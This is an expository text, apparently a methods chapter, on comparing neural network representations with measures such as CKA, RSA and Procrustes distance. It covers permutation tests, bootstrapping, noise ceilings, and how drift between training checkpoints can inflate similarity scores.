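Linear CKA compares similarities. The researcher first subtracts each unit's average activation. In the toy network with four words the averages are 2.25 and 1.75, so cat moves from (0, 0) to (−2.25, −1.75), and dog from (1, 0) to (−1.25, −1.75). The similarity of two items is then the sum of the products of their activations, which is 5.875 for cat and dog and −6.125 for cat and van. If K and L are the tables of similarities from the two descriptions,

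CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ Lᵢⱼ²)

where the sums run over all entries, including the diagonal. This is the cosine between the two tables, and it runs from 0 to 1. If "yes" counts as 1 and "no" as 0, the toy network's ten answers for each word give the second table, L. The CKA between its activations and its answers is then 187.75 / √(625.25 × 57.25) = 0.99, close to the RSA score.

CKA and RSA use the same information. The table K is the table of squared straight-line distances with the row and column averages subtracted, the overall average added back, and the result multiplied by −½. CKA uses the sizes of the entries, while a rank correlation uses only the order of the distances. Suppose that one of 20 snapshots, perhaps the untrained network, is very far from all the others in both structure and behaviour, and that the other 19 show no relation at all. The distant snapshot is in 19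 of the 190 pairs, so Spearman's ρ would be about 0.27, but CKA and Pearson's r would both approach 1 as that snapshot moved farther away.

*Procrustes distance* measures how closely one set of activations can be laid over the other. After centring both sets and scaling them to the same overall size, the researcher looks for the rotation or reflection Q that brings them closest together:

d(X, Y) = min ‖XQ − Y‖

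Here X and Y hold the activations, with one row per item, and ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. Swapping two hidden units gives a distance of zero, because a reflection undoes the swap. If one layer has fewer units than the other, the researcher can add columns of zeros to it. Klabunde and colleagues note in their survey that Procrustes distance can also be calculated from the similarity tables alone. All three methods therefore summarise the same relations among the items, but in different ways.

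Other measures allow more than rotations. *Linear predictivity* measures how well a weighted sum of one network's activations can predict each activation of the other. *Canonical correlation analysis* (CCA) finds the weighted sums of each network's activations that correlate most strongly with each other. This flexibility is a problem when there are more units than inputs, as in a comparison of two 4,096-unit layers over 100 photographs, because CCA can then find a perfect match between almost any two networks.

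### Which measures track behaviour?

A useful structural measure should usually put two networks farther apart if they behave differently. *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence* (Bo, Soni and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 19 vision models and 20 sets of images. It correlated a matrix of the structural similarity between every two models with a matrix of the similarity between their classifications. This is the snapshot design with separate models in place of snapshots. Procrustes distance matched behaviour best, with an average correlation of 0.70. The average was 0.66 for linear CKA, 0.53 for RSA, 0.30 for linear predictivity and 0.22 for CCA.

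These figures probably overstate how well the best measures perform. The models included untrained versions of four architectures, which behave very differently from trained ones, so a measure could score well just by telling the two groups apart. Procrustes distance separated them far more clearly than linear predictivity or CCA did. The researchers also got the classifications from a linear classifier trained on the same activations they were comparing, so some match between structure and behaviour was built in.

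The ReSi benchmark used a wider range of tests. Klabunde and colleagues compared 24 measures on 14 network architectures and seven datasets. Two of the six tests used behaviour, namely the accuracy gaps and output differences described above. The other four checked whether a measure could detect known differences, such as whether networks had learned from correct or random labels, or how far apart two layers were. The table sets the rankings from all six tests beside the correlations that Bo and colleagues found:

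| Measure | Correlation with behaviour (Bo and colleagues) | ReSi rank: language | ReSi rank: vision | ReSi rank: graphs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Procrustes | 0.70 | 7 | 6 | 10 |
| Linear CKA | 0.66 | 1 | 8 | 11 |
| RSA | 0.53 | 5 | 13 | 2 |
| Linear regression | 0.30 | 13 | 10 | 14 |
| Distance correlation | – | 2 | 2 | 3 |

No measure was best in every domain. Distance correlation was the most consistent. It is closely related to RSA, but subtracts the row and column averages from each distance matrix before comparing the matrices. Small details also affected the results. A version of Procrustes distance that skips the scaling step ranked 4th in language, 11th in vision and 5th in graphs.

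ReSi's test on output differences is its most relevant part for testing structure against behaviour. For that test, Klabunde and colleagues recommend RSA for graphs, distance correlation for language, and Jaccard similarity for vision. Jaccard similarity measures how many of each item's nearest neighbours are the same in both networks.

The choice of measure can change the conclusion. For the ResNet18 image classifiers, the correlation between structural similarity and similarity of outputs ranged from −0.41 to 0.45 across the 24 measures. A researcher who tried them all and reported only one could have claimed either a moderate positive correlation or a moderate negative one. It is safer to choose the main measure before seeing the results and to report at least one other.

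### Combining measures

Since the measures capture different things, a combination might do better than any one of them. In *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems*, Wu, Saha and colleagues (2026) combined measures for 35 vision models using similarity network fusion, a method from genetics. Each measure yields a network in which links join similar models. The method repeatedly adjusts each network towards the average of the others, giving most weight to each model's nearest neighbours, then averages them all. This strengthens links that several measures support and tends to weaken those that only one supports.

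The researchers then tested how well the combined measure separated families of models with the same architecture and type of training. They used d′, which is the average similarity within families minus the average similarity between families, divided by the typical spread of the similarities. The combined measure had a d′ of 12.42, compared with 3.95 for RSA, 3.91 for CKA and 2.96 for Procrustes distance. Simply averaging the measures separated the families less well than combining them this way.

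This is a large improvement, but on a different task. Bo and colleagues found that behaviour barely distinguishes families of architectures. The best behavioural measure separated them with an average d′ of only 0.61. A structural measure that separates families sharply may therefore reflect differences that have little effect on what the models do. The method also strengthens links between models that share neighbours, so it should sharpen the groups somewhat. Wu and colleagues say the separate measures are still needed to find out which properties make two models similar.

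### How many inputs and units are enough?

Every activation-based measure is an estimate from a limited sample of inputs and, in brain recordings, a limited sample of neurons. Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Centered Kernel Distance*, worked out how the error depends on both. They studied a relative of CKA that takes the squared difference between two similarity tables where CKA takes their cosine:

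CKD² = ⟨K, K⟩ + ⟨L, L⟩ − 2⟨K, L⟩

Here ⟨K, L⟩ is the average product of matching entries, after centring and dividing each table by its number of units. Estimating it directly from a sample gives a biased result, because some of the products compare an input or a neuron with itself and are too large. Leaving those products out removes the bias completely. Xiong and colleagues proved that the bias in CKA and squared Procrustes distance cannot be removed completely, though it can be reduced.

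They also proved a limit on the variance of the corrected estimate. With M inputs and N₁ and N₂ units sampled from the two systems, the variance is at most a constant times

CKD² × ε + ε², where ε = 1/M + 1/N₁ + 1/N₂

With 100 inputs and 100 units from each system, ε is 0.03. Using 1,000 inputs with the same units lowers it only to 0.021, because most of the remaining error comes from the limited number of units. Using 200 inputs and 200 units lowers it to 0.015 with less than half as many measurements. The researchers therefore advise keeping the numbers of inputs and units about equal. The rate at which the error falls does not depend on how complex the inputs are, so photographs do not necessarily need far more samples than simple patterns. Results from simulations, trained image networks and recordings from monkeys' visual cortex agreed with the theory.

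Xiong and colleagues do not claim that their distance is better than the alternatives, and it has a drawback for comparing checkpoints. Doubling all the activations in one network changes their distance but not RSA, CKA or the scaled version of Procrustes distance. Their results carry over to a form of RSA that compares centred squared distances, but not to rank correlations. The sampling problem is simpler for checkpoints than for the brain. A researcher can record every unit in a layer, so the error comes from the choice of inputs, and adding more inputs is usually easy.

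## When is a score statistically significant?

Two unrelated descriptions can get a high RSA score by chance, especially when there are few items. Researchers measure this risk with a *p-value*, which is the probability that two unrelated descriptions would score at least as high as the observed score. By convention, a score is statistically significant if its p-value is 0.05 or less.

Statistical software gives a p-value with every correlation, but the usual formula assumes that the pairs of values are independent. Distances are not independent, because each of the n items is part of n − 1 distances.

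In the earlier example of 20 snapshots, one snapshot was far from the others in both descriptions. It affected 19 of the 190 pairs and raised Spearman's ρ to about 0.27. If the pairs were independent, that would give a p-value of about 0.0001. But the two descriptions agree only on which snapshot is the outlier, which would happen by chance one time in 20.

### The permutation test

The permutation test does not need the pairs to be independent. It has five steps:

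1. Calculate the RSA score for the real data.
2. Put the items of one matrix in a random order, moving each item's row and column together. Leave the other matrix as it is.
3. Calculate the score again.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are B relabellings, and count how many of them, b, match or beat the real score.
5. Calculate p = (1 + b)/(1 + B).

If 12 of 999 relabellings match or beat the real score, for example, p is 13/1,000, or 0.013.

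Moving rows and columns together keeps each snapshot's distances together and changes only which snapshot they belong to, so the 19 large distances in one matrix line up with the 19 in the other in about one relabelling out of 20. Shuffling the 190 distances one by one would scatter the large ones across the matrix, where they would almost never line up, and the real score would look much more unusual than it is.

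The ones in the formula count the real labelling as one of the possible labellings. If there is no relation, the real score is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 1 + B scores. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) use this argument in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* to prove that unrelated descriptions give a p-value of 0.05 or less at most 5% of the time. Leaving out the ones makes false positives too common. With only 20 relabellings, they would occur 2/21, or 9.5%, of the time, according to a formula in *A Riemannian Generalization of Wilks' Lambda for Testing Differences Among Brain Connectomes* (2025).

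Correcting for dependence can change a p-value greatly. *Hyperbolic Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared two matrices over 13 exhibits. One matrix recorded how often visitors attended both exhibits in a pair. For one of the models, treating the 78 pairs as independent gave a p-value of about 0.0000013. A test using 10,000 relabellings of the exhibits gave 0.0026, which is still significant but 2,000 times larger. This test still doesn't account for another kind of dependence, which arises because each visitor's route contributes to several pairs.

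### How many snapshots does the test need?

The four snapshots from the worked example scored 0.943. If their six pairs were independent, all 720 orders of the behavioural distances would be equally likely. Six of those orders would match the structural distances at least as well as the observed order does. These are the perfect match and the five orders that differ from it by swapping two neighbouring ranks. The one-sided p-value would be 6/720, or 0.008.

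However, four snapshots can be labelled in only 24 ways. Swapping the labels of snapshots 1 and 2 in the behavioural matrix exchanges distance 1–3 with 2–3 and 1–4 with 2–4, which lowers the score to 0.543. Reversing the order of the snapshots gives 0.771, the highest score among the 23 wrong labellings. Only the real labelling reaches 0.943, so p is 1/24, or 0.042, which is five times the first figure and only just significant.

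No score can do better than this with four snapshots, because the real labelling always counts as one of the 24. The number of snapshots therefore sets a lower limit on the p-value:

| Snapshots | Pairs | Possible labellings | Smallest p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 1/6 = 0.167 |
| 4 | 6 | 24 | 1/24 = 0.042 |
| 5 | 10 | 120 | 1/120 = 0.008 |

Three snapshots can never give a significant result, even if the match is perfect, because they have only six possible labellings and the p-value therefore cannot fall below 1/6. Drawing 10,000 random relabellings does not help, since they would only repeat the same six. With so few snapshots, it is better to go through every labelling once. With many snapshots that takes too long, so researchers draw B random relabellings instead. The smallest possible p-value is then 1/(1 + B), so a p-value of 0.001 requires at least 999 relabellings.

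Ties can raise the lowest possible p-value. In the toy network with cat, dog, van and truck, swapping cat with truck and dog with van leaves both matrices unchanged. Two of the 24 labellings therefore give the top score, so p is 2/24, or 0.083, and the score of more than 0.99 is not significant. For a theory that only separates animals from vehicles, eight labellings give the same matrix, so p can't fall below 0.33 with these four words.

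A non-significant score from a few snapshots is weak evidence that structure and behaviour are unrelated. Simulation can estimate a test's power, which is its probability of detecting a real relation. *Similarity-based representation factorization for revealing interpretable dimensions in representational data* (2026) built similarity matrices from known features, added noise, and counted how often a permutation test detected each feature in 1,000 repeats. A researcher could do the same with simulated snapshots before deciding how many real ones to save.

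The test also assumes that all labellings are equally likely if the two matrices are unrelated. This assumption can fail when items come in groups. Suppose a researcher saves four snapshots from each of five training runs. Snapshots from the same run may be close together in both matrices because they share a starting point, and relabelling all 20 freely would break up the runs. Gröger and colleagues recommend restricted relabelling in such cases. The researcher could reorder snapshots only within each run, which still allows almost eight million labellings. Snapshots from a single run are also ordered in time, which needs separate tests.

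### What can a significant score tell us?

A permutation test over items can show that two matrices are related. It doesn't show that the relation would appear with other items or in other systems, or that a rival description would match less well. Those claims need different tests:

| Question | Usual test |
|---|---|
| Is there any relation? | Relabel the items |
| Would it hold for new items? | Resample the items |
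| Would it hold for new systems? | Compare scores across people, animals or training runs |
| Is one description a better match than another? | Test the difference between their scores |

*Statistical inference on representational geometries*, by Heiko Schütt and colleagues, calls the test for whether two descriptions are related at all a low bar that most models should pass. Since even very different representations tend to have positive scores, a significant score mainly shows that both descriptions carry some information about the items. It gives little support to any particular model, because a quite different model might score as well or better.

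Chong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment of Visual Brain Encoding Models with Individual Perceptual Similarity Judgments*, tested both for a relation and for a difference. Eight people arranged 100 images by similarity. The researchers compared each person's arrangement with recordings of that person's brain activity and with the output of a model trained to predict that activity. Both comparisons gave significant scores for all eight people. The scores averaged 0.146 for the recordings and 0.198 for the model, and a separate test on the eight differences gave a p-value of 0.008. This is the smallest p-value this two-sided test can give with eight people, so the model scored higher for every one of them.

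The same study also tested whether people who made similar judgements had similar brain activity. The items in that analysis were the people, which gave 28 pairs, so the researchers shuffled the labels of the people instead of the images. The labels to shuffle are always those of the items that the rows of the matrix represent.

To find out whether a relation would hold for new people, researchers usually calculate one score per person and test whether the average is above zero. The standard test is a t-test, but *Recurrence affects the geometry of visual representations across the ventral visual stream* instead randomly multiplied each participant's result by +1 or −1, repeated this 10,000 times, and checked how often the average was as high as the real one. Training runs can take the place of people. For example, a researcher can train ten networks from different random seeds, calculate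 a score for each, and test the ten scores. A single run can't support a claim about how such networks generally develop, no matter how many snapshots it provides.

### Bootstrapping

New items are harder to deal with, since a single item has no score of its own. The usual solution is the *bootstrap*, which uses the existing items as a stand-in for all the items the researcher might have chosen. The researcher draws n items at random from the n available, putting each one back so that some appear several times and others not at all, and computes the RSA score for the new set. The researcher repeats this a thousand or more times, and the spread of the scores estimates how much the result depends on the choice of items.

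A draw from the four snapshots can include repeats, such as 1, 1, 3 and 4. The distance between the two copies of snapshot 1 is zero in both matrices, so including it would raise the score, just as including the diagonal would. Schütt and colleagues leave such pairs out.

*Computational mechanisms underlying cortical responses to the affordance properties of visual scenes* avoided repeats by sampling 90% of the items without replacement. Any two such samples share most of their items, so their scores vary less than scores from new samples would. For a simple average, the spread would be a third of the true standard error, so the researcher would have to multiply it by three.

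Bootstrapping over subjects works the same way, except that the researcher resamples people or animals and keeps the items fixed. Whether to resample subjects or items depends on the claim. A study of how the brain represents finger movements can include all five fingers, so there are no new items to generalise to. In vision studies, researchers can show only some of the possible images, but they usually want their conclusions to apply to the rest.

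Schütt and colleagues simulated what happens when researchers ignore the choice of items. They created two models that matched the simulated brain data equally well over 1,000 items, then ran experiments with smaller random selections. In any one selection, one of the models will fit a little better by chance. Tests that allowed only for differences between subjects often gave a significant result for this chance advantage. Adding subjects increased the false-positive rate, which reached 60% with 40 subjects, because the advantage was measured more precisely. Tests that also resampled the items kept the rate below 5%. By the same logic, training 40 networks and testing them all on the same ten words would give a very precise result for those words, but it might not hold for others.

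It is possible to resample subjects and items together, but the obvious way of doing so counts the measurement noise three times. The variance of a score has one part that comes from the choice of subjects, one from the choice of items and one from noise. Suppose these are 1, 2 and 3, so the true variance is 6. Resampling only subjects gives 1 + 3 = 4, and resampling only items gives 2 + 3 = 5, because the noise comes along each time. Resampling both gives 1 + 2 + 3 × 3 = 12, twice the true value. The correction is

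corrected variance = 2 × (subjects only + items only) − both

which here is 2 × (4 + 5) − 12 = 6. Without it, the test is valid but misses many real differences.

The researchers tested the corrected method on artificial brain scans generated from the layers of AlexNet, to see whether it could identify which layer had produced the data. Its estimates of uncertainty were accurate with at least about 20 subjects and 40 items. They were too large with fewer items, which makes a test overcautious, and too small with fewer subjects, which produces false positives. A t-test across subjects is therefore safer for small groups. The corrected method was also accurate on real recordings from mice when there were at least about 40 images.

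These numbers are a problem for the snapshot design. A bootstrap with four snapshots is close to useless, since fewer than one resample in ten contains all four. Even with 40, the bootstrap assumes that the snapshots are a random sample from a larger population, which checkpoints saved every 1,000 steps are not.

If one of the two descriptions being compared is adjustable, it can get a higher score by fitting the noise in the data as well as the real pattern. For example, a researcher might combine the distances from several layers, using the weights that give the highest score. To keep the comparison fair, Schütt and colleagues choose the weights on some of the items and subjects and calculate the score on the others. This requires at least six items, so that each half contains three items, which give three distances.

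### Noise ceilings

A score as low as 0.40 could be close to the best any description can do with noisy data. The *noise ceiling* estimates the score that a perfect description would get. Researchers usually calculate it from how well different people's matrices agree, because a description that is right for the whole group still can't predict the noise and personal quirks in each person's matrix.

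The noise ceiling is a range. For the lower end, the researcher correlates each person's matrix with the average matrix of everyone else, then averages the results. This tends to be too low because the average of the others is noisy. For the upper end, the average also includes the person being compared, which makes the result too high because that person's noise is on both sides of the comparison.

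Suppose any two people's matrices correlate at 0.25 and differ only because of independent noise of equal size. A perfect description would then correlate with each person's matrix at √0.25, or 0.50. The ceiling would run from 0.42 to 0.59 with eight people and from 0.46 to 0.54 with 20. In either case, a score of 0.40 would mean that the description captures most of what can be measured.

Researchers use the noise ceiling in different ways. Bavaresco, Klarić and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception*, compared language models' representations of image captions with brain activity in people who saw the images. They divided their RSA scores by the noise ceilings so that they could compare brain regions with noisier recordings to the rest. *Many but not all deep neural network audio models capture brain responses* plots the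 ceiling beside its undivided scores. Showing both numbers is usually clearer, because dividing hides how noisy the data were and can produce scores above 1, which look impossible. In the example with eight people, dividing the perfect score of 0.50 by the lower end of the ceiling gives 1.2.

A description that reaches the ceiling may still be wrong in ways that these data can't show but better data might. If the ceiling is not clearly above zero, people's matrices are not reliably similar to each other, and there is little point in comparing models.

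When a researcher compares the weights of a network's snapshots with the snapshots' answers, only noise in the answers can lower the noise ceiling. If the network samples its answers at random, the researcher can ask all the questions several times and estimate the ceiling from the repetitions, as one would from different people. If the network always gives the same answers, the ceiling is 1 for that set of questions, so a low score must have another cause, such as a poor choice of distance or a real mismatch.

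### Testing many layers

A network has many layers, and researchers often don't know in advance which one should match the behaviour. Suppose they test 12 layers that are unrelated to the behaviour, and each test has a 5% chance of a false positive. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. Neighbouring layers are usually similar, so the real figure is lower, but still well above 5%.

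The Bonferroni correction is the simplest remedy. It divides the threshold by the number of tests, so with 12 layers a p-value would have to be below 0.0042. A test on five snapshots could never meet that threshold, because its smallest possible p-value is 0.008. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results, which suits a survey of many layers or models, where a few false positives do little harm.

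If the claim is about the best layer, the permutation test can include the search for that layer. After each relabelling, the researcher calculates the score for every layer and keeps only the highest. The p-value comes from comparing the real highest score with these scores. Each relabelling must be the same for all layers, so that similar layers stay similar. This makes the test less strict than Bonferroni when the layers largely repeat each other. The same procedure works for reporting the best of several distance measures.

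### Do larger models become more alike?

In 2024, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that as AI models become more capable, their internal representations become more alike, even if one model learns from text and another from images. Gröger and colleagues, some of them at the Swiss university EPFL, suspected that the similarity scores were rising for other reasons. Maria Brbić says in EPFL's *Do AI systems learn the same view of the world?* (2026) that they began by asking why two random, untrained models should have any similarity.

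CKA can give unrelated layers a high score when they have many units, because it includes the diagonal of each similarity table. In a wide layer with random activations, each input is far more similar to itself than to any other, so two unrelated tables agree in having a large diagonal. With n inputs and d units in each layer, the CKA between random activations is about d/(d + n). For 1,000 inputs, that is 0.09 with 100 units and 0.80 with 4,000. The effect is smaller for real activations, which are less random, but wider layers still get higher scores. RSA leaves out the diagonal, and its score for unrelated data stayed near zero at every width in Gröger and colleagues' simulations.

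The number of layers also matters, for RSA as for other measures, because studies of convergence often report the highest score over all pairs of layers. Two models with 12 layers each have 144 pairs, while two with 48 layers each have 2,304, so the deeper models have more chances of a high score.

To correct for both, the researchers relabelled the inputs and took as a threshold, τ, the score that only about 5% of relabellings exceed. The calibrated score is

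(score − τ)/(1 − τ)

or zero if the score is below the threshold. In the example with four snapshots, τ is the second-highest of the 24 scores, 0.771, so the score of 0.943 becomes 0.172/0.229, or 0.75. When the original score is the highest over many layers, τ must come from the highest scores after relabelling. Calibrating each pair of layers separately and then taking the maximum still favoured deeper models in the simulations.

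The researchers then repeated the MIT comparison with 1,024 images and their captions and 204 pairs of vision and language models. For each measure, they correlated the similarity scores with the capability of the language model:

| Measure | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA without the diagonal | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes | 0.89 | 0.39 |
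| Shared nearest neighbours | 0.85 | 0.84 |

The last measure is the share of each input's ten nearest neighbours that are the same in both models. Chance would give only about 1%, whatever the width of the layers, so calibration hardly changes the score. The researchers conclude that more capable models increasingly agree on which inputs are close together, but not on how far apart they are.

There is good evidence that the overall trend depends on width and depth, though correlations of 0.45 and 0.39 suggest that it became much weaker but did not disappear. It is hard to say how certain those figures are, because the 204 pairs come from only 12 language models and 17 vision models and so are not independent.

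All 204 pairs of models remained significantly similar after calibration, most with a p-value of about 0.002, the lowest that 500 relabellings can give. These p-values barely differed between models, but the calibrated scores showed which kind of similarity grew with capability.

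## Can drift over time make unrelated descriptions look aligned?

Snapshots from one training run can get an RSA score close to 1 even if their structure and behaviour change independently. Both descriptions usually change gradually, so two snapshots tend to differ more in each as their *lag* increases, meaning the time or number of training steps between them. If both sets of distances grow with lag, they will correlate whether or not anything else connects them.

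### Why distances grow with lag

A random walk is the simplest model of gradual change. Suppose a network has D weights and that, between one snapshot and the next, each weight moves by a random amount with mean zero and variance s², independently of every other movement. The difference between snapshots i and j is the sum of the |i − j| steps between them. The variances of independent steps add up, so each weight contributes s²|i − j| to the expected squared distance, and all D weights together give

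E‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² = D s² |i − j|

where xᵢ is the list of weights at snapshot i and E means the expected value. Doubling the lag doubles the expected squared distance.

Individual distances vary around this value, but proportionally less as D grows. If the steps follow a normal distribution, the squared change in one weight has variance 2(s²|i − j|)², and the total over D weights has variance 2D(s²|i − j|)². Dividing the standard deviation by the expected value gives a relative spread of √(2/D). The spread is as large as the expected value when there are two weights, so the lag predicts any particular distance poorly, but it falls to 0.1% of the expected value when there are two million.

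Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, give a geometric reason. When a walk has far more dimensions than steps, the steps are almost at right angles to each other. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared distance between two points on the walk is then approximately the sum of the squared lengths of the steps between them. The steps need not be normally distributed, but they must vary in many more independent directions than there are steps.

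Now suppose that behaviour follows a second, independent walk. If both walks have many dimensions, both lists of distances order the pairs by lag, starting at lag 1, and only the order among pairs with the same lag is random. For equally spaced snapshots that form N pairs, the expected Spearman correlation is N/(N + 1). With 20 snapshots that is 190/191, or 0.995, even though the two walks are independent. Pearson's r also approaches 1 as D grows.

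A network's answers can drift in the same way. Suppose it answers 200 yes-or-no questions, and each answer has a 5% chance of flipping between one snapshot and the next. The expected share of answers that differ at lag L is ½(1 − 0.9ᴸ), which is 5% at lag 1, 9.5% at lag 2 and 43% at lag 19. Adding questions reduces the random spread around these values, just as adding weights does.

The four snapshots in the worked example follow this pattern. In both lists, the three smallest distances are between neighbouring snapshots, the next two are at a lag of 2, and the largest is between snapshots 1 and 4. Two unrelated walks that order their distances this way would score 6/7, or 0.857, on average. They would reach the observed 0.943 about one time in three, although the permutation test gave that score a p-value of 0.042.

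### Does real training drift like this?

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein compared random walks with the training of ResNet-50, an image classifier with about 25 million weights. They used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. In a long random walk with many dimensions, one direction accounts for about 60% of the variance and two account for almost 80%. The walk traces a smooth curve when plotted along those two directions, so a smooth curve through a network's checkpoints is not evidence that training moved in a consistent direction. ResNet-50's path resembled a random walk, except that the first direction accounted for even more of the variance, as would happen if the weights also drifted steadily in one direction.

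Steady movement strengthens the effect of lag. If the weights also move a distance m in the same direction at every step, the expected squared distance increases by m²|i − j|², which grows faster with lag than the random part.

The effect weakens if something pulls the weights back towards a fixed point, as can happen once a network has settled near a good solution. Let each step remove a fraction α of the distance to that point and then add random noise. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein show that in many dimensions the walk stops moving away from the point but never returns to it, and instead wanders around at a nearly constant distance r. From then on, the expected squared distance between two snapshots is

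2r²(1 − (1 − α)ᴸ)

where L is the number of steps between them. If α is 0.01, it reaches half its final value after 69 steps and 99% after about 460. Snapshots saved 1,000 steps apart would then all be about equally far from each other. A simple linear image classifier came closer to this pattern by the middle of its training, but ResNet-50 did not settle in this way.

Lag also affects brain recordings. In *NeuroLens*, Lyu, Chen and colleagues (2026) analysed three months of recordings from a mouse learning a visual task. The raw activity became less similar as the gap between recording days grew. Meanwhile, the mouse's decisions became more accurate and the electrodes picked up fewer and fewer neurons. An RSA with recording days as items could therefore find a match between brain and behaviour that came partly from the loss of recorded neurons.

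### Why free relabelling does not protect against drift

The ordinary permutation test would not reveal the problem. Relabelling the snapshots at random removes any connection between the two matrices, but it also scrambles the snapshots' order in time, so the relabelled scores centre on zero. With 20 snapshots from two unrelated walks, the real score of about 0.995 would exceed all 999 relabelled scores, giving a p-value of 0.001.

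The test assumes that all labellings are equally likely, a property called *exchangeability*. This assumption is reasonable for separate photographs but fails for snapshots of a random walk, because snapshot 1 is extremely unlikely to lie next to snapshot 20 and far from snapshot 2.

Ecologists know this problem from the Mantel test, because places close together tend to have similar climates, species and genes, a pattern called autocorrelation. Guillot and Rousset (2011), in *Dismantling the Mantel tests*, simulated pairs of independent variables that were each autocorrelated across a map. At a 5% threshold, the Mantel test gave false positives in 25% to 40% of cases with 50 sites and in up to 55% with 200, under the strongest autocorrelation they tried. For a more realistic case, they paired real elevations at 196 places in Cameroon with a simulated variable that had the same autocorrelation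 as a parasitic worm infection there. In this case, even a version of the test meant to control for geographical distance had a false-positive rate of 27.5%.

Pierre Legendre and Marie-Josée Fortin concluded in 2010 that Mantel tests have correct error rates for spatially structured data. Guillot and Rousset suspected that the simulations behind that claim contained no autocorrelation, or only over distances much shorter than the study area. Legendre, Fortin and Borcard replied in *Should the Mantel test be used in spatial analysis?* (2015) that the test's null hypothesis is that the distances in two matrices are unrelated, not that the underlying variables are independent. They also said that using the test to control for spatial correlation is incorrect. Both sides therefore agree that a significant Mantel test does not show that two autocorrelated variables depend on each other.

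Legendre and colleagues recommend using the test only for questions that concern distances alone, and analysing the original variables otherwise. The snapshot design does not obviously meet this condition. Its distances are computed from weights and answers, each of which belongs to a single snapshot rather than to a pair. Quilodrán and Montoya-Burgos (2023) call such variables point variables in *Benchmarking the Mantel test and derived methods for testing association*. But analysing the original variables would be hard here, because 20 snapshots are far too few for an ordinary regression on millions of weights.

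More variables make the bias worse. Crabot, Clappe and colleagues (2019), in *Testing the Mantel statistic with a spatially-constrained permutation procedure*, found that it increased as they went from one variable to ten, and a network has millions. They also found that it decreased with more samples, whereas Guillot and Rousset found that it increased. The results probably differ because Guillot and Rousset added sites within the same area, while in the simulations by Crabot and colleagues each site depended on its nearest neighbours, so autocorrelation covered a smaller part of a larger sample. Saving more checkpoints from the same stretch of training is like adding sites within the same area, so it will probably make false positives more common.

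### Timing can also bias the input design

A researcher has to present words or pictures in some order, and brain responses measured close together share noise, which can make those responses look more alike. Cai, Schuck and colleagues (2019) showed this in *Representational structure or task structure?*, using brain scans from a task with 16 conditions, some of which often followed others. Ordinary RSA sorted the conditions into three groups that matched the structure of the task. When the researchers put random noise through the same analysis, they got almost the same groups. The matrix from the noise explained 84% of the variance in the matrix from the brain scans.

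The signal in these scans lasts for more than 12 seconds after an event, so responses to successive events overlap. Regression can separate them, but the errors in its estimates are then correlated. If U is the true covariance between the activity patterns for the conditions, X describes the timing of the events and Σ is the covariance of the noise over time, the estimated patterns have covariance

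U + (XᵀX)⁻¹XᵀΣX(XᵀX)⁻¹

The second term contains no information about how the brain represents the conditions. Skipping the regression does not remove the bias, because noise in the raw signal also persists from one moment to the next. Cai and colleagues showed this by applying the task's timing to scans of people at rest. The resulting matrices also had structure, and timing and noise explained about half of its variance.

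Presenting the conditions in a well-balanced random order reduces the bias. Comparing patterns from separate scanning runs, as cross-validated distances do, also helps, but it makes correlations between patterns too low overall. Cai and colleagues developed a Bayesian version of RSA that estimates U directly from the scans, which reduced the bias considerably, though some remained when the signal was very weak. A network that processes every input separately doesn't have this problem, but a language model that receives all the items in one long conversation might.

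### Partial correlation on lag

*Partial correlation* is the correlation left between two variables once a third, such as lag, is accounted for. If S stands for the structural distances, B for the behavioural distances and L for the lags, it is

r(S, B given L) = [r(S, B) − r(S, L) × r(B, L)] / √[(1 − r(S, L)²)(1 − r(B, L)²)]

In the four-snapshot example, each matrix has a rank correlation of 0.926 with lag, so the partial correlation is (0.943 − 0.857)/(1 − 0.857), or 0.60. The subtracted 0.857 equals the average score of two unrelated walks. The remainder depends only on the order of pairs with equal lag, and there are three pairs at lag 1 and two at lag 2. A value of 0.60 is weak evidence, since unrelated walks would score at least that high about a third of the time.

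With Pearson's r, partial correlation removes only a straight-line effect of lag. Suppose we have five snapshots, the structural distance is the square root of the lag, and the share of differing answers is 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 and 0.9375 at lags 1 to 4. Lag completely determines both measures, but their partial correlation is above 0.99 because both curves bend the same way. Using ranks avoids this particular error because both curves rise throughout.

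A partial correlation also needs its own significance test, and free relabelling still gives too many false positives. In the simulations where the partial Mantel test performed worst, Guillot and Rousset found an average partial correlation of 0.005, so the estimates were correct on average, but they varied much more from one simulation to the next than free relabelling predicts. Legendre and colleagues also found that regression on a matrix of geographical distances leaves spatial structure in the data.

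A peer reviewer raised a similar objection to Schafer's *Neural Trajectories of Conceptually Related Events*, which compared activity in the hippocampus with people's choices in a social game. The study controlled for the time between decisions, and adding the square of that time hardly changed the results. The reviewer pointed out that the brain distances still depended on time after the linear correction, and suggested using only pairs of decisions more than two apart, which were almost independent. This works when autocorrelation fades quickly, but in a random walk, distances keep growing as the lag increases.

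For a drifting network, it is better to compare only pairs with the same lag. The researcher can calculate one correlation for the pairs at lag 1, another for those at lag 2, and so on, then average them. This removes the effect of lag, whatever its shape, but if training slows down, late pairs can still be closer than early pairs at the same lag in both descriptions.

### Comparing successive snapshots

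A simpler option is to use only the distance from each snapshot to the next. These pairs of snapshots all have the same lag and, in a random walk, share no steps, so the researcher can relabel the distances freely. Twenty snapshots give 19 such distances instead of 190. In the four-snapshot example, the structural distances are 0.52, 0.58 and 0.66, and the behavioural ones are 0.24, 0.20 and 0.27. Their rank correlation is 0.50. Three of the six possible orders give a correlation at least that high, so the p-value is also 0.50.

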